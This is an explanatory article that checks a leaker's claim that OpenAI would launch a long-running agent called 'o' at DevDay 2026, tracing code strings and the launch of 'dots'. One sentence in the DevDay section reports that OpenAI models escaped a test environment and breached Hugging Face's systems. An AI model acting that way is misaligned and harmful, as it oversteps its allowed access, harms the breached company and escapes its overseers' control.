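# The claim that OpenAI would launch a long-running agent called "o"

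## What did the X user claim, and when?

On 26 September 2026, an X user who posts as Leo (@synthwavedd) wrote that OpenAI would unveil an agent called "o" at its developer conference three days later. Leo said the agent would run on a variant of Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, and take on long tasks. On 29 September, OpenAI launched agents that run on Astra and are available around the clock, but it named them "dots".

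### Agents, long tasks and DevDay

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions with tools, such as a browser, files or apps. A chatbot, by contrast, uses a large language model (LLM) to answer a question, then waits for the person to type again. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, settled on the definition "LLMs calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and the loop is the important part. The model receives a goal and a list of tools, and writes a request to use one of them, for instance to open a web page. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result. The model uses the result to choose the next step, and the cycle repeats until the job is finished, the budget runs out or a person has to decide something.

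OpenAI's promotional video for Astra illustrates the difference between an agent and a chatbot. The model formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while it searched for food and booked a tennis court, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. A chatbot could have explained how to book the court. Willison also complained that OpenAI's definitions of "agent" were much vaguer than his. This matters a little here because a prediction that a company will launch "an agent" is hard to get wrong if the company can apply the word to almost anything.

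A long-running task is work that takes an agent hours or days, usually across many steps and without constant prompting. Most tests of agents involve much shorter jobs. In simulations that OpenAI describes on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra needed roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a set of test jobs on a computer. OpenAI's conference programme includes a session on a much longer run, in which its coding agent, Codex, spent over 1,000 hours (nearly six weeks if it never stopped) keeping software builds and tests passing. Long tasks are technically difficult because a model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time (its context window), and a job of several days produces far more than that.

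OpenAI launched an always-on agent, meaning one that persists between conversations and can start or continue work while its user is away. *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026), a hands-on review from the day of the launch, described dots as persistent agents that retain context and keep working over time. Persistence and long tasks usually go together, but an agent could work on one job for thirty hours without persisting afterward, and a persistent agent could run for a year doing only short tasks such as sorting email. Leo's claim was about the length of the work, so treating persistence as the same thing would give the claim too much credit.

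DevDay is OpenAI's annual conference for software developers, and the company shows new products in its opening keynote. The 2025 conference was on 6 October. The next was on 29 September 2026 at Fort Mason in San Francisco, and Willison (2026) reported from there in *OpenAI DevDay 2026 live blog*. The keynote was due to start at about ten in the morning. Shipper counted more than 20 launches that day. Scribner (2026) pointed out in *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference* that OpenAI came to the conference under scrutiny over AI safety. In July the public had learned that OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A new agent that works for long stretches without supervision was therefore bound to attract attention.

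OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, or Astra for short, on 3 September 2026, just over three weeks before Leo's post. It replaced GPT-5.6 Sol as the company's top model. A limited set of organisations got it first, and OpenAI promised it within days to paying ChatGPT users and to developers who build on its models. Subscribers to the more expensive plans could also use GPT-6 Astra Pro. The GPT-6 family also included GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna by 22 September, when Willison wrote about them.

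### The parts of the claim

Leo's posts made several claims, some of which could be true while others are false. For example, OpenAI could have launched the product Leo had in mind under another name, or used the name "o" for a different product. It therefore makes sense to check each claim separately rather than give a single verdict of "right" or "wrong".

| Part of the claim | What would bear it out |
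|---|---|
| The agent's name is "o" | OpenAI uses that name for the product, in public or in a confirmed internal record |
| OpenAI will unveil it at DevDay on 29 September | An announcement at the conference |
| It runs on an Astra variant, "aeon" | OpenAI identifies the model and says how it differs from ordinary Astra |
| Its purpose is long-running tasks | Documentation or demonstrations of work that lasts hours or days |
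| It will compete with Grok Bot and Hermes Agent, two rival agents | The product does much the same jobs for much the same users |
| OpenAI has spent months developing it | Dated traces of earlier work on the same product |
| OpenAI made an acquisition for it, which Leo did not name | OpenAI or the acquired company ties the purchase to the product |

Some parts of the claim were easier to guess than others. The date was easy because OpenAI was likely to use DevDay to launch a product it wanted developers to notice, and the more than 20 launches there could easily have included an agent. The agent's purpose was only slightly harder to guess. Meta had released Muse, an always-on personal agent, three weeks before the conference, and it had quickly climbed to the top of the App Store's list, according to *With Dots, OpenAI Wants You to Stop Being Afraid of Its AI* (Wright, 2026). Someone without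 inside information could have guessed in late September that OpenAI would respond with its own agent, running on some form of the company's best model.

"Months of development" was an even safer claim, since few products of this size take less time. An earlier public report also suggested a long development period. In April 2026, TestingCatalog's *OpenAI develops platform for always on agents on ChatGPT* described a new section of ChatGPT where users would create agents and run them around the clock as "teammates". TestingCatalog, which tracks unreleased products and features, posted an early look on X on 21 April, just over five months before Leo's post. The similar description isn't enough to establish whether that project became the September product. OpenAI's internal codename for the April project was Hermes, which is unrelated to Hermes Agent, the rival product Leo mentioned.

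The name was the boldest part of the claim. Nobody could have derived something as specific as a single letter from the conference schedule or from what competitors were doing, although OpenAI had used "o" before in the names of models such as o3-mini. Leo could have meant either the public name or an internal working name, which often differ. If Leo meant the public name, the launch of dots settles the question. If "o" was a working name, Leo could have been right and still misled every reader who expected to see it on stage, and only OpenAI's internal records or staff could confirm it.

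"Aeon" is similarly ambiguous. Other people had also noticed this internal OpenAI label before DevDay, but they disagreed about whether it stood for a variant of Astra or a feature of an agent. "Variant" could itself mean a model trained further for long tasks, or the ordinary model with different settings and more computing time. An outsider could also easily mistake an unchanged model for a new one, because the software around it can make it behave quite differently. So confirmation that the product runs on Astra would support only half of this part of the claim.

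The rivalry is more a judgement than a prediction, and reviewers can reasonably differ on which products to compare. Leo's claim about the acquisition gave neither the company's name nor the date of the deal, so almost any purchase of a small firm with some connection to agents could later be taken as confirmation, and no announcement could prove the claim false. It may well be true, but it can't count for much in Leo's favour unless someone involved identifies the deal.

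Leo did not say in the posts which subscribers would get the agent, how soon, or at what price. Beyond the general idea of long tasks, Leo also did not explain what the agent could do, such as which apps it could work in or how long it could run before it needed help. These details would have made the claim more useful and much easier to refute.

### Dating the post

The post's ID number is good evidence of when it appeared. X gives every post a long number, and the leading part is the time in milliseconds since a fixed moment in November 2010. Shifting the number right by 22 bits, which is the same as dividing it by 2²² (4,194,304) and dropping the remainder, extracts that time. Adding 1,288,834,974,657 converts it to milliseconds since the start of 1970, the usual starting point for computer clocks.

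Leo's post has the number 2103736834454954430, so the sum runs as follows:

- 2,103,736,834,454,954,430 ÷ 4,194,304 = 501,569,946,874, without the remainder
- 501,569,946,874 + 1,288,834,974,657 = 1,790,404,921,531 milliseconds

The post went up at 06:42:01 UTC on 26 September 2026, which is 20,722 full days and a little over 24,121 seconds after the start of 1970. In San Francisco it was still 23:42 on Friday 25 September, so an American reader may see the earlier date on the post.

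The news site RuntimeWire published a report on the claim at 07:56 UTC the same morning, about 74 minutes after the time encoded in the number. The two times are consistent, and the report rules out Leo having written the post after the conference. Leo posted a little under three and a half days before the keynote. The claim sometimes appears with an October 2026 date, but the post and the conference were both in September.

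### Leo's record

Leo already had a reputation by then. On 19 August, Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026) called "leo" "a reliable AI leaker" with more than 34,000 followers and mentioned a Discord channel where people discuss the leaks. It also warned that the rumour mill around AI models is "noisy and sometimes wrong". The endorsement is useful because Axios is an established news outlet, but it is thin because the article did not say which leaks had earned the word "reliable" and gave no dated hit or miss on OpenAI's products that a reader could check. Without a list of earlier predictions and their outcomes, nobody can estimate Leo's success rate.

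Release dates would be an unreliable test in any case, because a company can change its plans after a leak. OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing after it determined that the model's hacking abilities could reach the "critical" level in the company's own risk rules, so a leaker who had accurately passed on the original schedule would have looked wrong. A guessed date can also turn out to be right. Axios found that in August some of the people waiting for Astra were using numerology to predict its release, and when enough people guess, one of them will usually be right.

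Readers can also easily mistake the spread of a leak for confirmation of it. According to Axios, Leo usually posts something first, and then an account called Chubby, run by Kim Isenberg and followed by more than 130,000 people, picks it up. A writer, investor or chief executive may then add some speculation. A reader may end up seeing the same claim four or five times, all based on one post. The RuntimeWire report helps establish when Leo posted, but it is not a second source for what the post predicted.

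Other accounts work from material that outsiders have some chance of checking. Tibor Blaho, who had about 39,400 followers on X in August, shares what he finds by reverse engineering, which means examining finished software to work out how it functions and what its makers have left inside it. A label or switch in an app's code does not prove that a launch is coming, but it exists independently of anything Leo wrote, and other people can look for it.

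## What other evidence was there before DevDay?

Between late August and 28 September, people looking through OpenAI's software found several signs of agents that keep working in the background, including the name "o". Most of these finds reached the public through posts on X and then news articles about the posts.

### How unreleased features become visible

Software companies often put the code for a new feature into an app weeks or months before launch. A feature flag, which is a switch in the code, keeps the feature off for everyone except chosen users. This lets engineers add their work in small pieces and lets the company turn the feature on without releasing a new version. But anyone who has installed the app already has the unfinished feature on their computer and can search the files for unfamiliar words.

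This is even easier with Codex, because OpenAI publishes much of the code. *Codex CLI Feature Flags in v0.135* (2026), a guide for developers, lists seventeen documented flags in the stable version from May and describes a command for managing them. OpenAI's engineers also add flags in public. On 10 April, adrian-openai (2026) proposed a flag for "agent identity" in *Add use_agent_identity feature flag*, as the first of four planned changes, and merged it into Codex the next day. The engineer noted that Codex would behave as before while the flag was off. The engineer's summary doesn't support reading the flag as an early trace of an agent with its own name and email address, though someone looking for "o" in September could easily have read it that way. "Identity" could just as well refer to the credentials a program uses to log in.

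Translation files are another good place to look. An app available in dozens of languages usually keeps its visible text separate from the rest of its code, and each line may include a note explaining what it refers to. These notes can be very revealing because translators need to know what the words mean.

Apps also rely on configuration entries, stored values such as a product's display name, its price or the model it should use. An app may fetch these from the company's servers each time it opens, so a new name can appear on some people's screens and vanish an hour later without an app update. This can happen when someone switches on a flag for the wrong group, or publishes a line of text before hiding the feature it describes.

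A genuine string of this kind shows that someone at the company typed it, and usually that someone was working on something related. It's good evidence of a name if it appears where users would eventually read it. It's much weaker evidence of timing, since code rarely contains a launch date, and a few words give only a rough idea of what a product does. The company may also abandon the work. OpenAI's *Feature Maturity*, a guide to the labels on Codex features, defines "under development" as "Not ready for use" and warns that OpenAI may change or remove anything marked "experimental".

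Some of these strings do turn out to be accurate. On 6 November 2026, EconoTimes' *Codex Usage Records Surface ‘gpt-6.2-astra’ Identifier* (2026) described a model name that had appeared in Codex's usage records. Outsiders could learn almost nothing from the identifier except the name, and the model's price, specifications and release plan were all unknown. Later that month, Epoch AI (November 2026) published test results for a model with the same name in "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?"

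### The clues in order of time

The first clue of late summer came on 27 August, when WIRED reported that OpenAI was developing a "Persistent mode" for Codex. Headlines elsewhere soon described an agent that never stops. *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* (2026), an independent reading of the public code from 3 September, described a more limited agent. In late August OpenAI had added a template of instructions for the model. Under these instructions, the agent finishes a piece of work and then writes itself a note with the goal, the current state, what would count as finished and when to check again. It then sleeps. While work is active, it wakes every one to three minutes, acts if needed and goes back to sleep. It waits longer between checks when progress is slow. The instructions also state that running longer gives the agent no extra permissions.

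This template was the best public evidence of what OpenAI was building, because you can learn far more from a set of instructions than from a label. But it was a poor guide to timing. Although the menu option existed ("Continue working until put to sleep"), the app's requests to OpenAI's servers still marked the setting as disabled, and a spokesperson had said that OpenAI had no plans to release it soon. OpenAI launched its always-on agents, called dots, in September, 33 days after WIRED's report. The spokesperson may still have been right, since Persistent mode was a setting in Codex and dots are a separate product in ChatGPT.

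On 3 September, the day OpenAI released Astra, a report described the string "gpt-6-astra-aeon" in a feature flag in Codex Desktop, the app version of Codex. It is unclear who found it first. The string suggested that OpenAI had some special use for Astra, but it didn't contain a launch date, a description or any link to a product called "o".

The clues to the name came later in the month. ChatGPT's upgrade screen, where users compare paid plans, briefly showed some of them a line about "o", an always-on assistant. *OpenAI prepara nova versão do ChatGPT que nunca dorme* (França, 2026), an article on the Brazilian technology site Canaltech, credits TestingCatalog and an X user named Jake Boggs with sharing it first. The article came out on 28 September at 22:00 UTC, 19 hours before the keynote was due to start. França wrote that OpenAI was "testing" the assistant, which goes a little beyond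 the evidence, since the line shows that somebody had written sales text but not that anybody was using the product.

A note to translators also gave the product's name as a lowercase "o". This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the name, because OpenAI had a practical reason to write it. "O" means "the" in Portuguese and "or" in Spanish, so without an explanation a translator might well have translated the letter or capitalized it. A hoaxer could have invented the note, but it would be an odd choice. The note also fits França's report that "o" appeared as the assistant's display name in ChatGPT's internal settings.

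The same settings linked the suffix "-o" to email addresses. França took this as a sign that the assistant might handle messages or carry out tasks for the user by email. It could also mean that each assistant would have its own address, built from the user's name, that people could write to directly. The settings fit both explanations, but the second would better explain the suffix, since an assistant doesn't need one to read its user's inbox.

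The plan details were less informative. França reported that a new $100-a-month Pro subscription might include "o" and access to OpenAI's most advanced models. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists plans at $100, $200 and $500 and describes only the $500 plan as new, so the $100 plan may have existed already. A correct price on the upgrade screen makes it more likely that the text came from OpenAI, but it doesn't show which subscribers would get the assistant, because OpenAI could move the feature to another plan right up to launch.

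OpenAI staff also posted hints before the conference, but these are very weak evidence. Employees have good reason to build excitement before a launch event, and with so many announcements to come, a vague hint was almost certain to fit one of them.

The DevDay programme's mention of "a persistent personal agent" shouldn't count as evidence from before the event, because OpenAI may have added it later. The phrase appears in the description of a session about a 2am outage, which the agent helps engineers investigate. It would have been a strong hint if it had been public in mid-September. But the same programme uses the past tense for the new models, tools and agents that OpenAI "introduced" this year, so OpenAI must have edited at least part of it during or after the event, and could have changed the session description at the same time.

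### Two readings of "aeon"

Leo and TestingCatalog disagreed about what "aeon" was. Leo called it a variant of Astra and said the new agent would run on it. TestingCatalog said the label referred to an existing feature, the custom agents that people could build in ChatGPT with workspace accounts (the kind a company or school buys for its members).

Leo took the string as an early sign of a special model that OpenAI had prepared for long tasks. If TestingCatalog was right instead, some customers were already using whatever "aeon" referred to, and the string had no bearing on DevDay.

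The form of the string slightly favours Leo. It begins with "gpt-6-astra", as a model's identifier would, and an engineer labelling a feature had no obvious need to put the model's name first. The string's location also fits TestingCatalog's account slightly less well, because Codex Desktop is mainly a tool for programmers and the custom agents belong to ChatGPT. Neither point is strong, because companies often share flags between their apps. They also give the same model separate identifiers for products that use it with different settings, so that they can track costs or change one product without affecting the others.

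"Gpt-6-astra-aeon" may have meant "Astra, as set up for the custom agents". In that case, Leo could fairly have called it a variant, and TestingCatalog could fairly have tied it to an existing feature. But it would not have been a new model, which is what most readers would take "variant" to mean.

TestingCatalog's explanation is also more credible because the account had little reason to prefer it without grounds. An account that reports on unreleased products gets more attention for a secret model than for a label for something customers already have. The word "aeon" may have misled people. It means an immensely long time, which seems to suit an agent built for long tasks, but internal names often have no such meaning. OpenAI's codename for its April project, for example, was Hermes, and nobody could have worked out from the name what that project did.

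Outsiders could have settled the question by observing which requests carried the label. If it appeared whenever someone in a workspace account ran a custom agent in early September, TestingCatalog was right about its use. Showing that Leo was right about the model would have required finding a difference in behaviour that changed settings couldn't explain, which is very hard to do from outside the company.

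### Was Leo an independent source?

By the evening of 28 September, Leo's post, RuntimeWire's report, posts by TestingCatalog and Boggs, and an article on Canaltech had all mentioned an agent called "o". How much each adds to the others as evidence depends on where it got the name.

Suppose a reader starts out thinking there's a 20% chance that OpenAI is about to launch an agent called "o", or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a report of the launch is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. One report multiplies the odds by three, giving 3 to 4, or about 43%. Three reports from people with separate sources multiply them by 27, giving 27 to 4, or about 87%. But if two of the three people simply repeated the first report, theirs would have followed it whether the claim was true or false, so they add no evidence and the probability stays at 43%. The starting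 figures are invented, but the gap between 43% and 87% illustrates how badly repetition can mislead.

A repeated claim is somewhat stronger evidence when the second person checks the original. If TestingCatalog and Boggs each saw the upgrade screen themselves, it is much harder to believe that one of them faked it. But both reports would still depend on a single line of OpenAI's text, and both would be wrong if OpenAI dropped the name the next day.

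Leo's post may well belong to the same chain. RuntimeWire illustrated its report with an image whose file name seems to preserve the post's opening words, which suggest that Leo began by saying OpenAI had leaked the product first. This is weak evidence, since an editor may shorten or reword a post when naming an image of it. But it fits França's account, in which the name became public through OpenAI's own screen and TestingCatalog and Boggs were the first to share it. The Canaltech article appeared more than two days after Leo's post, so its date doesn't show whether the screen came before the post. If Leo did begin by mentioning OpenAI's leak, at least one of the clues about "o" was already public at 06:42 UTC on 26 September.

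In that case, the name shouldn't count as Leo's discovery. The word "aeon" shouldn't either, because the string had been public for 23 days. Apart from the claims that were easy to guess or too vague to test, only the link between "o" and "aeon" would then be a possible sign of inside knowledge, and TestingCatalog disputed that link.

Leo could still have had a source inside OpenAI. Someone with a good source may hold back a story until the company accidentally reveals part of it, because publishing then is much less likely to expose the source. A post based on private information could look exactly like one pieced together from public scraps. To tell them apart, a reader would need a detail that was specific, correct and not already public.

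### OpenAI's earlier agents

The claim was also plausible before anybody found a string, because OpenAI had been moving towards such an agent for more than a year and a half. It launched Operator, an agent that controls a web browser, on 23 January 2025 as an early test version for Pro subscribers, according to allin-predictions.pages.dev (2025), a site that checks old predictions. ChatGPT agent followed in July 2025. In the talk *From Chat to Action*, Panero, an engineer who works on ChatGPT agent at OpenAI, placed the two in one line of development. Operator connected language models to the buttons and forms of real websites, and ChatGPT agent moved towards pursuing a goal over many steps.

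In April 2026 OpenAI added workspace agents, which are probably what TestingCatalog meant by "custom agents" when it explained "aeon". Hermes, a project TestingCatalog reported that same month, also seems more likely to have led to workspace agents than to a product that arrived in September. If so, Hermes is weak support for Leo's statement that OpenAI had spent months developing "o".

ChatGPT Work, which carries out longer jobs for the user, arrived in July 2026, and OpenAI soon gave it several of the abilities that an always-on agent needs. The 25 August entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* describes scheduled tasks that start when a Gmail message arrives, somebody posts in a Slack channel or a pull request (a proposed change to code) is updated on GitHub. ChatGPT Work could also log in to some websites, with the user entering the password, and keep working after the user stepped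 away. The user still had to decide in advance what would trigger a task and what ChatGPT should do. OpenAI was trying to hand both decisions to the model with Persistent mode, so the remaining step was fairly small. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also spoken in mid-2026 about proactive AI that runs constantly.

OpenAI had launched four agent products in eighteen months, so it was reasonable to expect another at DevDay. The best reason for doubt was Pulse, a feature that wrote each user a personal briefing every morning without being asked. OpenAI launched it in September 2025, and Altman once called it his favourite feature. According to *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI*, Pulse padded its briefings with matters that users had settled weeks earlier, interrupted them at the wrong moments and gave them more to read without getting anything done. OpenAI retired it on 17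 June 2026, a little over three months before DevDay.

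## What did OpenAI announce, and which parts of the claim were right?

OpenAI announced dots, always-on agents in ChatGPT, in the opening keynote of DevDay on the morning of 29 September. About 90 seconds in, Sam Altman promised the audience "the thing you've asked for the most", as Siegler (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's Dots Dichotomy*. A user gives a dot a goal, connects it to the apps it needs and decides what it may do without asking. According to OpenAI's release notes, each dot runs on GPT-6 Astra and has its own computer in the cloud.

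In *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*, Fried (2026) reported that Altman called dots "the real deal version of AI we've always imagined". He dismissed jobs such as booking a plane ticket as "trivial" and said OpenAI had wanted to be "way more ambitious". OpenAI's own teams were already using dots, according to *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026). When somebody posted a bug report in the company's Slack, a dot started investigating right away. When an early tester outside the company forgot to bill a publication, his dot noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it. These are success stories from launch day, so they're a better guide to what OpenAI wants people to do with dots than to how often dots succeed.

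OpenAI also previewed specialist agents for organisations. An ordinary dot helps one person and works through the apps that person has connected. An employer would instead give a specialist agent its own identity and login details and a single job, such as processing invoices. OpenAI tested specialist agents internally on invoice processing and procurement. It is starting customers on small pilots, in which its engineers help define each agent's responsibilities. Microsoft is working with OpenAI so that companies can manage these agents through Agent 365, Microsoft's system for governing AI agents.

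The other launches included GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI says comes close to Astra at a fifth of the price, and ChatGPT Space, a shared workspace for people and agents. Scribner also highlighted a tool for handing narrow, repetitive business decisions to AI.

### Who could get a dot, and for how much

At launch, OpenAI offered dots to adults on two paid plans, Pro and Business Premium, and rolled them out gradually. Pro started at $100 a month (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). A Business Premium seat costs $125 a month, or $100 with annual billing. Each subscriber got one dot. OpenAI plans to sell extra dots but gave no price (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*). Enterprise customers could try a beta version, which was off by default.

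Pro subscribers in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) had to wait. Forlini suggested that strict privacy laws might be the reason, since a dot probably collects immense amounts of data about its user. In December, Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that regulatory approvals had taken extra time. This is consistent with Forlini's guess but doesn't establish which rules caused the delay.

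Altman told Ortiz that OpenAI was starting small because dots use a lot of computing power and because a limited launch would help both the company and its users learn what people do with them. At DevDay he also told reporters to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday", according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of Casey Newton's reporting for the newsletter Platformer. He gave no date, and the mass-market product may not be a dot.

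The lowest monthly price of a plan with a dot fell from $100 to $20 in 64 days. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* that OpenAI was testing dots with some subscribers to the $20 Plus plan by 20 November. On 2 December, OpenAI gave dots to Plus subscribers worldwide at no extra cost.

| Plan | 29 September 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | No dot | No dot |
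| Plus ($20 a month) | No dot | One of the included features, worldwide |
| Pro (from $100 a month) | Gradual rollout, except in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK | Worldwide |
| Business Standard ($25 a month) | No dot | Worldwide |
| Business Premium ($125 a month) | Gradual rollout in supported markets | Worldwide |
| Enterprise | Beta, off by default | On by default, with a free trial until 13 January 2027 |

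According to Thesis9's *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026), "worldwide" here means the regions that OpenAI supports, and Plus subscribers must be 18 or over. Ortiz wrote that OpenAI would turn dots on by default for Enterprise when the free trial ended, but OpenAI's own *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, which should take precedence, describes them as already on by default.

A subscription doesn't give a dot unlimited use of OpenAI's other tools. For the first month, OpenAI didn't count any dot usage against a plan's allowance. By December, work that a dot started in Codex or ChatGPT Work counted at the normal rate, according to oaoage's *dots* (2026), a Japanese news report. The size of the allowance therefore now affects what a dot costs. OpenAI cut the allowance on the $200 plan at DevDay, mainly for new customers, then cancelled the cut on 29 October and doubled the allowance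 on the $100 and $500 plans.

OpenAI's December announcement also focused more on household tasks than the keynote did. It opened with examples of a dot catching an increase in an internet bill, asking for a refund when a television drops in price and watching for apartments within a budget. In September, Siegler had found the product confusing because OpenAI gave it a cute face and then talked mainly about office work. The newer examples suit a $20 plan better, but they're closer to the errands that Altman had called trivial.

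OpenAI said efficiency improvements made the wider release possible. Samir Ahmed, who led the work on dots, told Ortiz that researchers had been improving "the capability and token efficiency of our models". Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes, so a model that needs fewer of them for the same job costs less to run. Ahmed's remark might mean that dots now run on a newer model. OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra by November, but it is unclear whether dots run on it.

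### Checking the claim

The launch confirmed two of Leo's predictions, both among the easier ones to guess. The table lists a verdict on each part of the claim, based on what OpenAI and others had published by early December.

| Part of the claim | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI would unveil it at DevDay on 29 September | Confirmed | Fried reported the launch from the event that morning. |
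| Its purpose is long-running tasks | Confirmed | OpenAI introduced dots as agents for "ongoing work" that make progress between conversations. |
| It will compete with Grok Bot and Hermes Agent | Partly right | Siegler likens dots to Grok Bot, but Fried and Riley name Meta's Muse as the rival. |
| Its name is "o" | Wrong | OpenAI's release notes call the agents "dots". "O" was probably an earlier or internal name. |
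| It runs on an Astra variant, "aeon" | Partly right | OpenAI's release notes confirm GPT-6 Astra. Nobody has confirmed a separate variant. |
| OpenAI has spent months developing it | Unknown | This is very likely, but the earlier projects with known dates may have been separate. |
| OpenAI made an acquisition for it | Unknown | Neither OpenAI's release notes nor Riley's report ties a purchase to dots. |

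"Confirmed" in the second row means that Leo was right about what OpenAI wanted the agent to do. It does not cover how long a dot can keep making progress on one difficult job. Some of OpenAI's examples are long jobs, such as helping to build a website and a launch video and then looking for customers as the business grows. Others, such as watching apartment listings, are short checks repeated over a long time, so they require persistence more than the ability to do a long task.

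The launch coverage mostly compared dots with products that Leo had not named as rivals. Fried presented them as an answer to Muse, and Forlini added Instinct, an assistant that people message. Leo's choice of Grok Bot still looks reasonable. Shipper grouped dots with Grok Bot, Muse and OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Siegler thought the resemblance to Grok Bot might be deliberate, and suspected that OpenAI targeted both Meta's product and SpaceXAI's because it couldn't choose between them. Hermes Agent was not in Shipper's group or in Fried's account of the competition. It may still compete with dots for some users, but it was a strange product for Leo to single out three weeks after Muse had become a hit.

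The evidence for months of development is good but indirect. OpenAI's own teams and at least one outside tester had used dots before the launch, and a product that connects to more than 4,000 apps probably took more than a few weeks to build. In June, Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees OpenAI's core products, told Fortune (2026) that the company's goal was a single agent for both simple requests and complex tasks. Gizmodo's *Nevertheless, OpenAI Persists With New Always-On Agent* cites WIRED's observation that features in the command-line version of Codex, such as Persistent mode, tend to spread. Siegler also suspected that the project had been going for a while.

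None of this shows when work on dots began. Sottiaux described an aim, which a company can hold long before engineers build anything, and Persistent mode was a setting for programmers. The April project called Hermes now looks even less relevant, because it was very probably the same thing as workspace agents. OpenAI began to roll those out on 22 April, according to its *ChatGPT Business* (2026) release notes, a day after TestingCatalog posted its early look at Hermes on X.

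### Was "o" an earlier name for dots?

Leo was wrong about the name, since OpenAI launched the product as "dots" rather than "o". But OpenAI probably used "o" for the same product before the launch, because the text people found in ChatGPT closely matches dots. The upgrade screen described an always-on assistant and linked it to a $100-a-month Pro plan, and $100 was the lowest monthly price for a personal account with a dot. In the note to translators, OpenAI asked for a lowercase "o", and it also writes "dots" without a capital.

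The best match came later, in December, when OpenAI announced that dots would get their own email addresses, so that a user can forward a message and ask for help with it. The suffix "-o" in ChatGPT's internal settings had already suggested that each assistant would have an address. The announcement does not prove that the addresses will end in "-o", but it makes it hard to believe that "o" was an unrelated assistant that OpenAI dropped just before launching another with the same planned feature.

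OpenAI does not appear to have explained how the two names are related. Siegler noticed that users can style a dot as an "O", which could be left over from the earlier name or a coincidence, since a round letter is an obvious shape for a character called a dot. The new name and the look of the characters reminded Wright of the gummy candy Dots, and he read both as an effort to make OpenAI's agents seem less threatening. If so, a single letter would have worked much less well. But this is an outsider's interpretation, and OpenAI may have had a more practical reason, such as the difficulty of searching for a product called "o".

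OpenAI may have planned to launch the agent as "o" and changed the name late, or it may have used "o" as a placeholder while it kept the real name secret. In the first case, Leo's information was out of date. In the second, the name he had was never meant for the public.

The mistake is also a clue to where Leo got the name. Leo used the name in the ChatGPT text, not the one OpenAI announced three days later, and a shared unusual mistake is better evidence of copying than a shared correct answer. The error is what you'd expect if Leo had read the leaked text, or had heard about the product from an employee who used only the internal name. A source close to the launch itself is less likely, because someone who had seen the keynote slides or the launch page would probably have known about "dots". A late change of name would weaken this argument considerably.

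### Astra and "aeon"

Leo was right that the agent would run on Astra. OpenAI said so in the release notes, and Altman and other executives stressed at DevDay that dots would use GPT-6 Astra. They had a reason to specify the version, because a day earlier OpenAI had announced that it was scrapping the next one, GPT-6.1 Astra, over its behaviour in testing. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) described the model behind dots as "the existing GPT-6 Astra".

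This makes it unlikely that OpenAI trained a new model for dots and called it aeon. But a dot could run on a version of GPT-6 Astra with its own settings and internal label, and OpenAI could still truthfully say that GPT-6 Astra powers it. OpenAI sells the model in more than one form. Astra Ultrafast, which comes with the $500 plan, is a faster service tier, and Astra for Law, launched in mid-September, is a configuration for legal research.

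TestingCatalog's link between "aeon" and the custom agents in workspace accounts also has some new support. Since 28 May, people who build those agents have been able to choose GPT-5.5 and set the agent's reasoning effort. If the feature has its own list of models, it may well need an internal label for each one, and "gpt-6-astra-aeon" would be a natural label for Astra. In that case, the form of the string no longer favours Leo.

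Leo therefore deserves only a little credit for Astra, because the model was easy to guess. Leo deserves none so far for "aeon", though a plain statement from someone who worked on the product could change that.

### The unnamed acquisition

RuntimeWire suggested that Leo meant Ona, whose purchase OpenAI had announced in June 2026. Ona, formerly called Gitpod, provides ready-made cloud environments where programmers and coding agents can write and test software. The suggestion was sensible because an agent that keeps working after its user closes a laptop needs another computer to run on, and every dot has one.

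Codex Cloud, another product from the same day, fits Ona better. It gives each coding task an isolated workspace with the project's code and tools already in place, and it can continue while the user's computer is asleep. Ona was already selling something very similar. OpenAI could have used Ona's technology or staff for both products, but the purchase would make sense even if dots had never existed.

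OpenAI's release notes for dots and Codex Cloud don't mention Ona, and neither does Riley's report on the launch. The link between Ona and dots is still RuntimeWire's guess about what Leo meant. Even if OpenAI confirmed that Ona's engineers had built the dots' cloud computers, we still wouldn't know whether Leo meant Ona.

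## How does a dot keep working on a long task?

A dot can keep working on a long task because ordinary software around the model stores the goal, runs a cloud computer for the dot and calls Astra again whenever there is something to do.

In *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, Reynar (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of the early tester whose dot spotted a forgotten invoice and sent it once he approved. We don't know which emails or files the dot read, but the job is simple enough to trace through each part of the system.

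### From the goal to the report

The work starts with the user's goal, which can be an ongoing responsibility rather than a single job. Hoeijmakers (2026), who tried a dot in his own business for a few days, gives the example of monitoring outstanding invoices in *ChatGPT Dots*. Unlike sending one invoice, this task never ends, so the dot has to keep turning the goal into smaller tasks. A vague goal can cause mistakes from the start. If a publication pays only when an article appears, a dot that bills on delivery will bill too early, however well it carries out the remaining steps.

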